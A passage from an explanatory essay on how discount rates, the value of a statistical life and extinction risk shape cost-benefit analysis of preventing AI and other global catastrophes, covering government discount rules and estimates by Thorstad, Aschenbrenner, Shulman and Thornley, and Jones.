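Analysts who value lives in money can reach the same result another way, because the VSL rises with income. In year t it is u(c_t)/u′(c_t), and multiplying that by the discount factor gives:

VSL × D = u(c_t) / [u′(c₀) × (1 + δ)^t]

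The term u′(c_t), through which growth made later money less valuable, cancels out. This leaves the wellbeing that a future person would lose by dying, discounted only for pure time preference. So Ord's conclusion also follows from the economists' formulas, as long as the analyst lets the VSL grow and uses the same θ throughout.

The calculation for the $9 billion programme assumed that the value of a life stayed at $10 million for ten years. If that value instead rises by 2% a year, the discounted benefit to people now alive increases from $7.44 billion to $9.07 billion, and the programme passes the cost-benefit test without any weight on future people. The effect is larger over longer periods. If the value of a year of survival grows by 2% annually, a 3% discount rate works almost like a 1% rate, and the share of value after year 100 rises from 5% to about 38%.

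Whether the two effects cancel in practice depends on evidence that doesn't fit together well. If the VSL rises by ε per cent when income rises by 1%, the yearly discount on lives is roughly:

δ + θg − εg

The studies that Lashkari cites put ε between 0.5 and 1. An analyst who combined an ε of 1 with Jones's θ of 2 and growth of 2% would discount future lives by 2% a year, even with no pure time preference. A life fifty years from now would count for 37% of a life today. It isn't consistent to use a high θ for the discount rate and a low ε for the value of life, though someone committed to consumer sovereignty might defend the result because the ε comes from people's real choices. In the model behind the Ramsey rule, an ε of 1 or less implies a θ below 1, so the growth term should shrink too.

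This matters more if AI speeds up growth. In Jones's scenario of 10% growth a year, a θ of 2 implies a discount rate on money of at least 21%, so a dollar in ten years is worth at most 15 cents today. But people would by then consume 2.6 times as much, and the same θ implies that their VSL would be at least 6.7 times higher. An analyst who raised the discount rate but not the VSL would wrongly conclude that protecting this much richer society was worth very little.

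In 1983, Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin raised the best-known objection to discounting lives at a lower rate than money. Suppose a million dollars can save one life, this year or next. If the government invests the money at 3% for a year, it can save 1.03 lives, which at a 1.5% discount rate for lives are worth 1.015 lives today. Waiting looks better, and next year it will look better again, so the government never saves anyone. This puzzle depends on the assumption that saving a life costs the same every year. But a government that postpones protection against a catastrophe leaves people exposed in the meantime, and some chances to prevent the catastrophe may not come back. The assumption is doubtful even in ordinary medicine, because people can't trade, save or bank health like money, as Hayden Holmes notes in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*.

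Analysts also risk discounting twice, because the VSL already includes people's own discounting of the later years of their lives. A forty-year-old who pays to avoid dying this year is buying perhaps forty more years, and the amount they'll pay depends on how much they care about being alive at seventy. A VSL of $10 million spread over forty years is worth $250,000 a year if they don't discount, and about $433,000 a year if they discount at 3%. An analyst should therefore discount the VSL only between today and the year of the catastrophe, and not again over the years the victims would have lived. For the same reason, an analyst who sets δ to zero on ethical grounds but estimates the VSL from wages hasn't removed impatience from the calculation.

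### Why uncertainty lowers the rate over time

Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be over the next few centuries. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, showed in 1998 that this uncertainty is a reason to use lower rates for more distant benefits. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A dollar in a hundred years is worth 37 cents today at 1% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%. Its expected value is the average of the two, 18.5 cents, which is the same as under a constant rate of 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would understate that value, at 2 cents. The equivalent constant rate is 3.5% for a benefit in ten years and 1.2% for one in three hundred years. The longer the delay, the less the 7% case contributes to the expected value, until the result depends almost entirely on the lowest rate that might be right.

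Christian Gollier later found that if we compare what investments would be worth in the far future, instead of what future benefits are worth now, the same uncertainty seems to imply a rising rate. In 2010 he and Weitzman showed that both methods give a declining rate once we account for how much an extra dollar is worth in each case, provided that the uncertainty is persistent. Persistence matters because if growth is high in one decade and low in the next, the ups and downs largely cancel.

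The evidence on persistence suggests a modest decline in long-term rates. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) studied UK consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and too brief to lower long-term rates much. They found a larger decline only when they allowed for growth settling at a permanently different level. Even then, the risk-free rate fell by only 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years, and hardly at all after that.

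### The rates governments use

In 1990, according to Robinson, US federal agencies had to discount at 10%, which makes a benefit a century away worth less than one ten-thousandth of the same benefit today. OMB lowered the rate to 7% in 1992. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB's main guidance on regulation, kept the 7% rate to reflect the return on private investment and added a 3% rate to reflect how consumers trade present for future consumption. It also let agencies test a lower rate when a rule would have important effects on future generations.

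In November 2023, OMB lowered the standard rate to 2%. The draft had proposed 1.7%, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB also dropped the 7% rate and added a declining schedule. A summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell gives the schedule as 2.0% for effects up to 2079, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. One of OMB's nine peer reviewers wrote in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of the reviewers thought the new approach to discounting was ill-advised.

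The revision lasted little more than a year. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked it in 2025 and restored the 2003 text, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes. OMB does not appear to have replaced that text since, so American agencies are back to 3% and 7%. The White House uses only the 7% rate for its running tally of regulatory costs and savings under the same order, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

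Britain gave up the opportunity-cost approach in 2003 and adopted a rate of 3.5%, with lower rates after thirty years. Freeman and Groom recommended a starting rate of 3%. They lowered expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, raised θ from 1 to 1.25, kept δ at 0.5%, and subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes saving more valuable. The result was 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules. They then added 1 percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

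The government adopted the 3% headline rate in its autumn 2026 Budget. The University of York (2026) reports that the government accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The rest of the review's schedule should therefore be read as a proposal.

| Rule | Discount rates | Value today of $1 or £1 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 text, in force again since 2025 | 3% and 7% | 5 cents and 0.1 cents |
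| US, 2023 revision, revoked | 2.0%, falling to 1.1% | At least 14 cents |
| UK, February 2026, standard | 3.5%; 3.0% from year 31; 2.5% from year 76 | 5p |
| UK, February 2026, health and life | 1.5%; 1.286%; 1.071% | 28p |
| Freeman and Groom, standard | 3.0%; 2.5%; 2.25% | 8p |
| Freeman and Groom, protection against disasters | 1.5%; 1.0%; 0.75% | 34p |

The British rates for health and life are not directly comparable with the others, because they apply to health itself and not to a money value that may rise with income. Freeman and Groom recommend abolishing them and having officials convert health into money, let its value rise over time, and discount it like everything else. Under the February rules this would make almost no difference, because applying a 3.5% rate to health values that rise by 2% a year is equivalent to discounting health at about 1.5%. It would matter if officials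 adopted the single rate without raising the values.

The lowest rates in the table are for what Freeman and Groom call social insurance projects, which protect society against severe disasters. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. These projects do the most good when people are poorest, so the usual 1% addition for risk becomes a 0.5% subtraction. In the hypothetical country, this would roughly double the value of protecting people fifty years from now, from $5.0 billion under the standard rates to $10.5 billion.

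A programme to prevent AI-assisted engineered pandemics would have a good claim to this treatment. Programmes against loss of control are harder to classify. If a catastrophe kills everyone, there are no impoverished survivors for whom an extra pound would be especially valuable. And if AI makes people much richer before it becomes dangerous, safety measures would benefit a rich society. For very large projects that might change the economy's growth rate, Freeman and Groom advise against using a standard discount rate. They recommend estimating the effects on people's welfare directly, which would suit policy on advanced AI better than any row of the table. This approach would require officials to defend a value for δ openly.

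## Extinction risk as a reason to discount

An analyst who sets pure time preference to zero still has a reason to discount future benefits, because the people who would receive them may never exist. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out in the next hundred years, a benefit that arrives a hundred years from now has a 10% chance of reaching nobody, so its expected value is nine-tenths that of the same benefit today.

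Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change uses this argument to justify a rate of 0.1%. The rate is an extinction hazard, the probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. Over a century, it implies an extinction risk of 1 − 0.999^100, or just under 10%. The hazard enters the Ramsey rule in the same place as pure time preference, and economists often write both as δ, but the hazard discounts future wellbeing because it might never occur rather than because it occurs later.

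It is hard to say whether a hazard of 0.1% a year is too high or too low. The median estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10% for AI alone, though it had no deadline and wasn't limited to extinction. Assuming that the hazard stays at 0.1% forever is stranger, because it gives humanity only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed. If we think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%, the chance is 45%. Nearly all of that comes from the lower hazard, just as the lowest possible rate dominates over long periods in Weitzman's argument about uncertain discount rates.

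### The extinction discounting rule

Stern later defended the approach in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern 2018), which responds to an argument that Kenneth Arrow took from Tjalling Koopmans. The argument is that if humanity might go on forever and we count every generation equally, total wellbeing can be infinite under each of two policies, and then we can't say which policy is better. Arrow concluded, with some reluctance, that logic requires us to discount later generations.

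Chichilnisky and her co-authors avoid the problem by weighting each generation by the probability that it will exist. If the extinction hazard in year s is η_s, the probability that humanity survives to year t is:

π_t = (1 − η₁) × (1 − η₂) × … × (1 − η_t)

The analyst then adds up the total wellbeing of each generation, U_t, multiplied by that probability:

W = π₁U₁ + π₂U₂ + π₃U₃ + …

This is the extinction discounting rule, which treats everyone equally on the condition that they exist. James Mirrlees had stated the idea clearly in 1967, and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already allowed for it when he wrote that the interests of posterity count equally except to the extent that its existence is less certain.

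Chichilnisky and colleagues prove that the sum is finite if there are upper and lower limits to how good or bad a life can be and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With a hazard of 0.1%, the expected number of people is finite if the population is stable, but infinite if it grows by 1% a year forever. The authors think it is plausible that world population will eventually stabilise. Until it does, their rule can give later generations more total weight than the present one, because there are more people in them.

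Arrow also worried, more practically, that a society which didn't discount would have to save an intolerable share of its income for its descendants. The authors suggest that extinction discounting may ease this problem too. At Stern's rate it can't help much, since it lowers the weight on people a century away by only a tenth.

### Policies that change the risk

For most policies, putting extinction into the discount rate is a harmless shortcut. Suppose a government is considering a sea wall that would protect a city for two centuries. If an asteroid kills everyone before then, the wall will no longer be useful. Building the wall doesn't change the chance of an asteroid strike, so the government can simply reduce the wall's later benefits by the probability that nobody will be alive to enjoy them.

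In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) gives two conditions for discounting future utility because an event might occur. The policy must not affect the event's probability, and what follows the event must be equally good or bad whichever policy the government chooses. Events other than extinction can also meet these conditions. For climate policy, Mintz-Woo tentatively suggests a rate of 0.12% a year: Stern's 0.1% for extinction, 0.01% for the chance that people leave Earth, and 0.01% for the chance that they stay but the climate no longer affects them.

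Some philosophers dislike even this form of discounting. Derek Parfit objected that it misstates our moral view, because it implies that later harms are less important when we mean that they are less likely. John Broome would rather list the possible futures and give each a probability and a value. Mintz-Woo replies that the two methods rank policies the same way, and that discounting is easier because the analyst doesn't have to decide how bad extinction would be.

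That advantage disappears when a policy is meant to prevent extinction. A programme against AI catastrophe changes the probability of the event, so it fails Mintz-Woo's test. An analyst who uses the same survival probabilities with and without the programme will value the programme's main benefit at zero. The analyst has to calculate separate probabilities for each case, and comparing the two cases depends on what humanity's survival is worth.

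An official who estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe explicitly and then discounted at HM Treasury's full standard rate would count the same risk twice, because the rate already includes an allowance for catastrophes.

### The paradox of doom

If people come to believe that extinction is more likely, they have more reason to discount the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that this would make them less willing to invest in preventing extinction.

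In their model, humanity has a probability M of ending each year. If it survives, each person has a probability m of dying that year, whatever their age. The model includes no other reasons to discount. A selfish person doesn't care whether they die alone or with everybody else, so they multiply next year's wellbeing by (1 − m)(1 − M), the probability of being alive to enjoy it.

The head of a dynasty who cares about all its members equally instead gives next year's wellbeing a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate, because new members replace those who die. When births balance deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1, and only 1 − M is left. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing arrives at the same factor in the long run.

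The table shows how much weight each gives to wellbeing fifty years from now when the individual death risk m is 1% a year.

| Who is discounting | Yearly discount factor | Weight after 50 years if M = 0.1% | Weight after 50 years if M = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | (1 − m)(1 − M) | 58% | 37% |
| Dynasty or planner, stable population | 1 − M | 95% | 61% |

A dynasty can survive individual deaths through its descendants, but extinction kills the descendants too. The tenfold rise in M therefore cuts both weights by the same proportion, a little over a third. Growiec and Prettner also consider the case of a gene, which a parent passes on to only about half of their children. Births then make up for only some of the deaths, but extinction still counts in full.

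People's calculations depend on their belief about M rather than the true risk. The authors infer that warnings about extinction could backfire, because people who accept them become more focused on the present and invest less in prevention, which raises the risk further. They offer this as a partial explanation for why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. But they also write that governments currently behave as if M were close to zero. If so, extinction risk isn't what makes governments impatient today, and the paradox is only a prediction of what might happen once they take the risk seriously.

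### What prevention is worth when the risk is high

Growiec and Prettner derive discount factors, but they don't calculate how much a reduction in M is worth. A simple formula is enough to test their claim. Let u be the value of one year of humanity's survival, and let r be the discount rate for every reason except extinction. Without any risk of extinction, the future would be worth u/r today. If humanity may also end each year with a small probability M, the expected value of each later year shrinks by roughly r + M a year, so:

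V = u / (r + M)

Suppose a programme lowers M permanently by a small fixed amount. The gain per unit of risk removed is the slope of this formula:

u / (r + M)²

This falls as M rises, which supports the paradox. When extinction is likely anyway, the years that a small cut in risk might save are less likely to arrive.

The result is different if the programme removes a fixed proportion of the risk, such as a tenth. The number of percentage points removed then rises with M, and the gain is proportional to:

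uM / (r + M)²

This expression rises until M equals r, then falls. The table gives both gains, in years of humanity's survival, for a discount rate r of 1%.

| Extinction risk per year (M) | Value of the whole future | Permanent cut of 0.01 percentage points | Permanent cut of one-tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.9 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 50.0 | 0.25 | 2.63 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 0.03 | 1.52 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

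For proportional cuts, the paradox arises only when the yearly risk of extinction (M) is higher than the discount rate for all other reasons (r). Few estimates are that high. A 20% risk of extinction per century is a hazard of about 0.22% a year, well below the rates of 1% or more that governments use. At those rates, learning that extinction is twice as likely would make a proportional cut more valuable. The paradox applies most strongly to analysts who discount only for extinction (r = 0), because every increase in M then lowers the value of prevention, even for proportional cuts.

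AI risk usually enters these calculations in another way. Analysts tend to treat it as a danger that humanity faces once, over the next decade or two, rather than as a constant hazard. Suppose AI kills everyone soon with probability p, and humanity's future is worth S if it doesn't. The value of the future is (1 − p) × S, and cutting p by an amount Δp is worth:

Δp × S

The benefit of removing a given number of percentage points of AI risk doesn't depend on p, the initial level of risk. With r at 1% and a later hazard of 0.1% a year, S is worth 91 years of survival, so removing 0.1 percentage points of AI risk is worth about a month, whether the risk begins at 1% or 30%. A proportional cut is always worth more when p is higher. Later danger from other sources reduces the benefit because it lowers S.

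Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox. If people believed that an intervention would lower the risk, they could approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time. Growiec and Prettner treat this as a special case, but every cost-benefit analysis of prevention begins from an estimate of how much the programme lowers the risk. In the formula, a programme that removed the risk entirely would be worth u/r − u/(r + M), which always rises with M. But the value of a small fixed cut still falls as M rises, even when people believe in the programme, because the values in the table are already calculated for cuts that work.

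Their argument does apply to safety measures that take a long time to work. If a research institute needs twenty years to produce anything useful, an extinction risk of 1% a year means an 18% chance that nobody will be alive to use its results. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 2%. A higher risk is therefore a reason to prefer faster safety measures. It is not a reason for moving money from safety to other long-term investments, because a high risk of extinction also makes it less likely that anyone will benefit from a new railway or a larger pension fund.

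### High risk, low reward

The philosopher David Thorstad found a similar effect in the case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. Many longtermists believe that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because humanity's future could be so large. Many also believe the risk is very high; Toby Ord puts it at one in six by 2100. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that these two beliefs undermine each other.

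He starts with a model that Ord had used. Each century of human existence is worth v (here the value of a whole century rather than a life), each century carries the same probability q of extinction, and there is no other discounting. The value of the future is then:

v × [(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ + …] = v(1 − q)/q

The entire future is worth only four centuries like this one if q is 20%, but almost a thousand if q is 0.1%.

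Now suppose we can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but can't affect any later century. The probability of surviving this century rises by f × q. If humanity survives, it has this century, worth v, plus the same uncertain future as before, worth v(1 − q)/q. Together these come to v/q. The benefit is therefore:

(f × q) × (v/q) = f × v

The q cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century, because humanity still faces the same risk in the next. A cut of a given number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher, as in the formula for permanent cuts.

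A century of human existence is an enormous benefit by ordinary standards. With 10 billion people alive at a time, it contains a trillion life-years, so lowering this century's risk from 20% to 19% would be worth 50 billion life-years. But some arguments for longtermism rely on much smaller changes in probability. An action that removed one trillionth of this century's risk would be worth about one year of one person's life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. He accepts that some measures may be justified by their benefits to living people alone, and his argument doesn't count against those measures.

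More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when q is 20% and fifty centuries when q is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries at the higher risk and about 50,000 at the lower one. The level of risk therefore matters more when value is assumed to grow faster. If value does not grow, a policy adopted today that lowered the risk by a tenth in every future century would be a remarkable achievement, but it would be worth only five-ninths of a century when q is 20%.

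Some opponents of longtermism reach a similar conclusion by assuming pure time preference, which many philosophers consider unfair to future people. Thorstad notes that a high risk of extinction can replace this assumption. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving a thousand years, so wellbeing in the distant future counts for little even if we value everyone equally.

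### The time of perils

Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" between becoming able to destroy itself and learning to control its technology. If it survives, it may be safe for a very long time. Reducing the risk now would then raise the probability of reaching that safety, rather than only postponing extinction by a century.

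Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical value of prevention. Suppose the risk stays at q for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. From that point, the future is worth V_safe = v(1 − s)/s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − q)^N] + f × q × (1 − q)^(N − 1) × V_safe

The term before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than f × v. The term after it is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of being safe. In the table, q is 20% and the programme removes a tenth of this century's risk. The results are in centuries of human existence.

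| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

The reply therefore has to assume that the dangerous period is short and that the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day this weekend with a person who faces the same daily risk for a year. If the danger ends on Monday, it makes sense to give up a great deal to survive until then. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have left.

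These assumptions are in some tension with the reasons for thinking that the risk is high. People worry about extinction because technology has become more destructive, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. Thorstad considers several reasons why the risk might fall. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting more like a unified group. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people they act for by twenty at most, and the argument requires a much larger fall in risk than that. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Settlement would offer less protection against an AI system that could take over the Earth and then follow people to Mars.

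Thorstad doesn't examine whether AI itself might end the time of perils, for example if one advanced system controlled civilisation and managed its other risks, because he thinks this raises too many questions for a single paper. This possibility matters because treating AI as a danger that humanity faces only once assumes that the risk will fall afterwards. Anyone who assumes this needs to explain why people who have survived the arrival of advanced AI wouldn't face similar risks from later systems.

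The time-of-perils hypothesis matters mainly to people who give the distant future close to full weight, and less to an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At a discount rate of 2%, surviving the next few years is worth 47.6 years if the later extinction risk is 0.1% a year and 50 years if it is 0.001%. Without discounting, the same drop in risk raises the value from 1,000 years to 100,000.

### Growth and the end of the dangerous period

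Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic reason to expect the danger to pass. In the abstract of his original paper, which the blog Marginal Revolution printed in 2019 under the title *Existential risk and growth*, he suggests that we are advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

His model builds on earlier work by Charles Jones. Society divides its workers and researchers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. The extinction hazard rises with the amount of consumption, C, and falls with the amount of safety, H:

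hazard = constant × C^ε / H^β

The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety reduces it. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption benefits them less, and they have more to lose by dying, so they move resources from consumption to safety. At first, consumption growth dominates and the hazard rises. Later, if ε isn't too much larger than β, safety growth can dominate, and the hazard falls towards zero. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have used it to describe how pollution rises and then falls as countries become richer.

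If the hazard follows such a curve, slowing growth could be dangerous. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of development with a 1% risk of extinction each year. The total risk is 39% if the stage lasts fifty years, but 22% if it lasts twenty-five. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue that faster development typically lowers the probability that a catastrophe ever occurs, even if it raises the yearly risk for a while. Faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology and makes people willing to sacrifice more for safety sooner. In a December 2025 version, they add that stagnation isn't safe if risky technologies already exist, and find that the risk-minimising growth rate is usually positive and may be high.

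Some evidence supports the idea that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as an example. But climate change is already doing visible damage, whereas people would have no chance to learn from a first AI catastrophe.

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for the time-of-perils hypothesis, but he has several doubts about it. In the original model, risk comes from consumption, which makes sense for climate change but not for AI or engineered pathogens, where the danger comes from technology. Later versions partly meet this objection by relating risk to the level of technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids could be used to direct one at the Earth, and Ord thinks that researching such systems would be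 a bad idea. Finally, the hazard might keep rising for several centuries before it falls, and a long dangerous period makes prevention less valuable in Thorstad's calculations.

The benefit of faster growth also depends on which technologies speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state their result for an acceleration that is neutral between sectors. The result need not hold if AI companies improve their systems' capabilities much faster than anyone learns to control them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), another paper by Growiec and Prettner, models an economy without safety spending. The hazard rises with consumption in this model, so faster growth makes extinction more likely. Whether people should accept that risk depends on θ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. A planner will tolerate very little risk of extinction if θ is above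 1, however much faster the economy would grow, but much more if θ is 1 or below.

Both the original model and the Kuznets curve in the later versions assume that society chooses the best level of safety spending. But a country that pays to reduce extinction risk bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, because it protects everyone else too. Each government therefore has an incentive to leave the spending to others, and growth doesn't remove it. People in a richer world could want much more safety than their governments buy, and the risk could stay high long after they could afford to reduce it.

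## Estimates that count only people now alive

People who don't care about future generations still have a reason to pay for protection against an AI catastrophe, because it could kill them. Two estimates that cover AI and count only people now alive show how much safety spending this reason alone can justify. Shulman and Thornley test whether a fixed package of measures is worth its price, while Jones calculates the best level of spending. Both conclude that the United States spends far too little, but the amounts they consider are very different. Shulman and Thornley's package includes at most $1 billion a year for AI. Jones's model supports at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year.

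### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley take their risks mainly from Toby Ord. He estimates the chances over the next hundred years as 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people. An American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

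Most of the package is about pandemics. It would pay for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The measures against nuclear war include taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. For AI, the package would fund research on getting very powerful systems to do what people intend, research on how neural networks work, and work on rules and institutions. The listed costs total $319.6 billion over ten years, which the authors round up to $400 billion.

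If the whole package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as they assume, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. The rest is multiplication:

0.00055 × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives

181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The inputs are deliberately cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for the VSL, and 7% is the higher of the two standard US discount rates. The calculation also puts all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. Even so, the benefit is 1.6 times the cost.

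Some of that benefit goes to children born during the decade. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. This leaves $517 billion for the present generation, still more than $400 billion.

They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, more than twenty times the cost. If the present generation's share is still 80%, the benefit-cost ratio for people now alive is about 16. The new inputs raise the benefit about twelvefold. A factor of five comes from the larger risk reduction, the input with the least evidence.

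The margin is narrower if we value lives the way health systems often do. American analysts frequently cite a threshold of $50,000 for a year of life in good health. Shulman and Thornley consider this figure outdated and use $100,000 instead, which gives a benefit of $412 billion, just enough to cover the cost. At $50,000, the whole package would fail on the cautious inputs, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

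These estimates leave out some benefits, including protection against disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people and all the lives saved in other countries. The first omission matters a great deal for pandemics. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. Pandemics on this scale have occurred about once a century, so this part of the package can be justified from experience, but there is no such record for the AI part.

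### The AI part on its own

The package as a whole can be worth its cost even if some of its parts aren't. On the cautious inputs, lowering the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 is worth $6.46 billion to the United States. Dividing each part's cost by that amount gives the risk reduction needed to justify it, in units of 1 in 100,000. Shulman and Thornley give the costs but not the last column, which is calculated from their inputs.

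| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Federal biosecurity plans | $176.4bn | 27 in 100,000 |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4bn | 19 in 100,000 |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8bn | 0.1 in 100,000 |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10bn | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10bn | 1.5 in 100,000 |

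The AI programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000, or by 1.9 in 100,000 if we count only Americans now alive. Ord estimates the risk from AI at about 1% per decade, so the programme would have to remove only about 1/700 of it. If the risk is below 0.01%, as Yann LeCun believes, the programme would have to remove at least 15% of it, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion of research. People can therefore support the programme even if their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more, but not if they differ by a factor of a thousand.

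Regulators could use the same method. Executive orders since the Reagan administration have required US agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and in 2015 the Supreme Court indicated that agencies may not impose costs significantly larger than the benefits. Because an agency can't measure how much a rule on advanced AI would lower the risk of catastrophe, it could estimate what the rule costs, calculate how much the rule must reduce the risk to break even, and explain why it expects a larger reduction. But no one could check afterwards whether the risk fell by 1.5 in 100,000, so the agency would have to base its explanation on how the rule works.

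### How much spending is best?

A programme that passes a cost-benefit test may still be much smaller, or larger, than it should be. Jones looks for the best amount. In his model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of T years, with a probability p(x) that falls as spending rises. If humanity survives, the person enjoys the rest of their life, which has a total wellbeing of V. With a discount factor D, the person chooses x to maximise:

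u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × D × V

They should keep spending until another dollar costs them as much wellbeing today as it can be expected to save:

u′(c) = −p′(x) × D × V

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c) × c, and writing s for the share of income spent on safety gives:

s / (1 − s) = η × p × L

η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, p is the risk that remains, and L is the value of the person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Dividing a value of $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 gives an L of about 180. Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 1.8% of their income.

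This is only a rough guide, because η depends on how much people already spend. To find the best amount, Jones assumes a particular relationship between spending and risk. If z is total spending measured in years of GDP, his formula amounts to:

p = p₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^z]

The risk without any spending is p₀, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, p₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half. As Jones says in his slides, spending an entire year's GDP then reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would reduce it to 0.625%. He has no data to estimate φ or ξ, so he tries a wide range of values.

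The rest of the calibration is more conventional. The danger arrives after ten years, the discount rate is about 1% a year, and θ is 2. A forty-year-old with forty years left will have only thirty left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of life from 180 years of consumption to 135. Putting these numbers into the condition for the best level of spending gives:

2^(10s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

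Both sides are about 3 when s is 15.8%. Jones therefore reports that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, even though the calculation gives no weight to future generations. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

He then changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Share of GDP spent each year | Remaining risk | Share of removable risk eliminated |
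|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
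| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |

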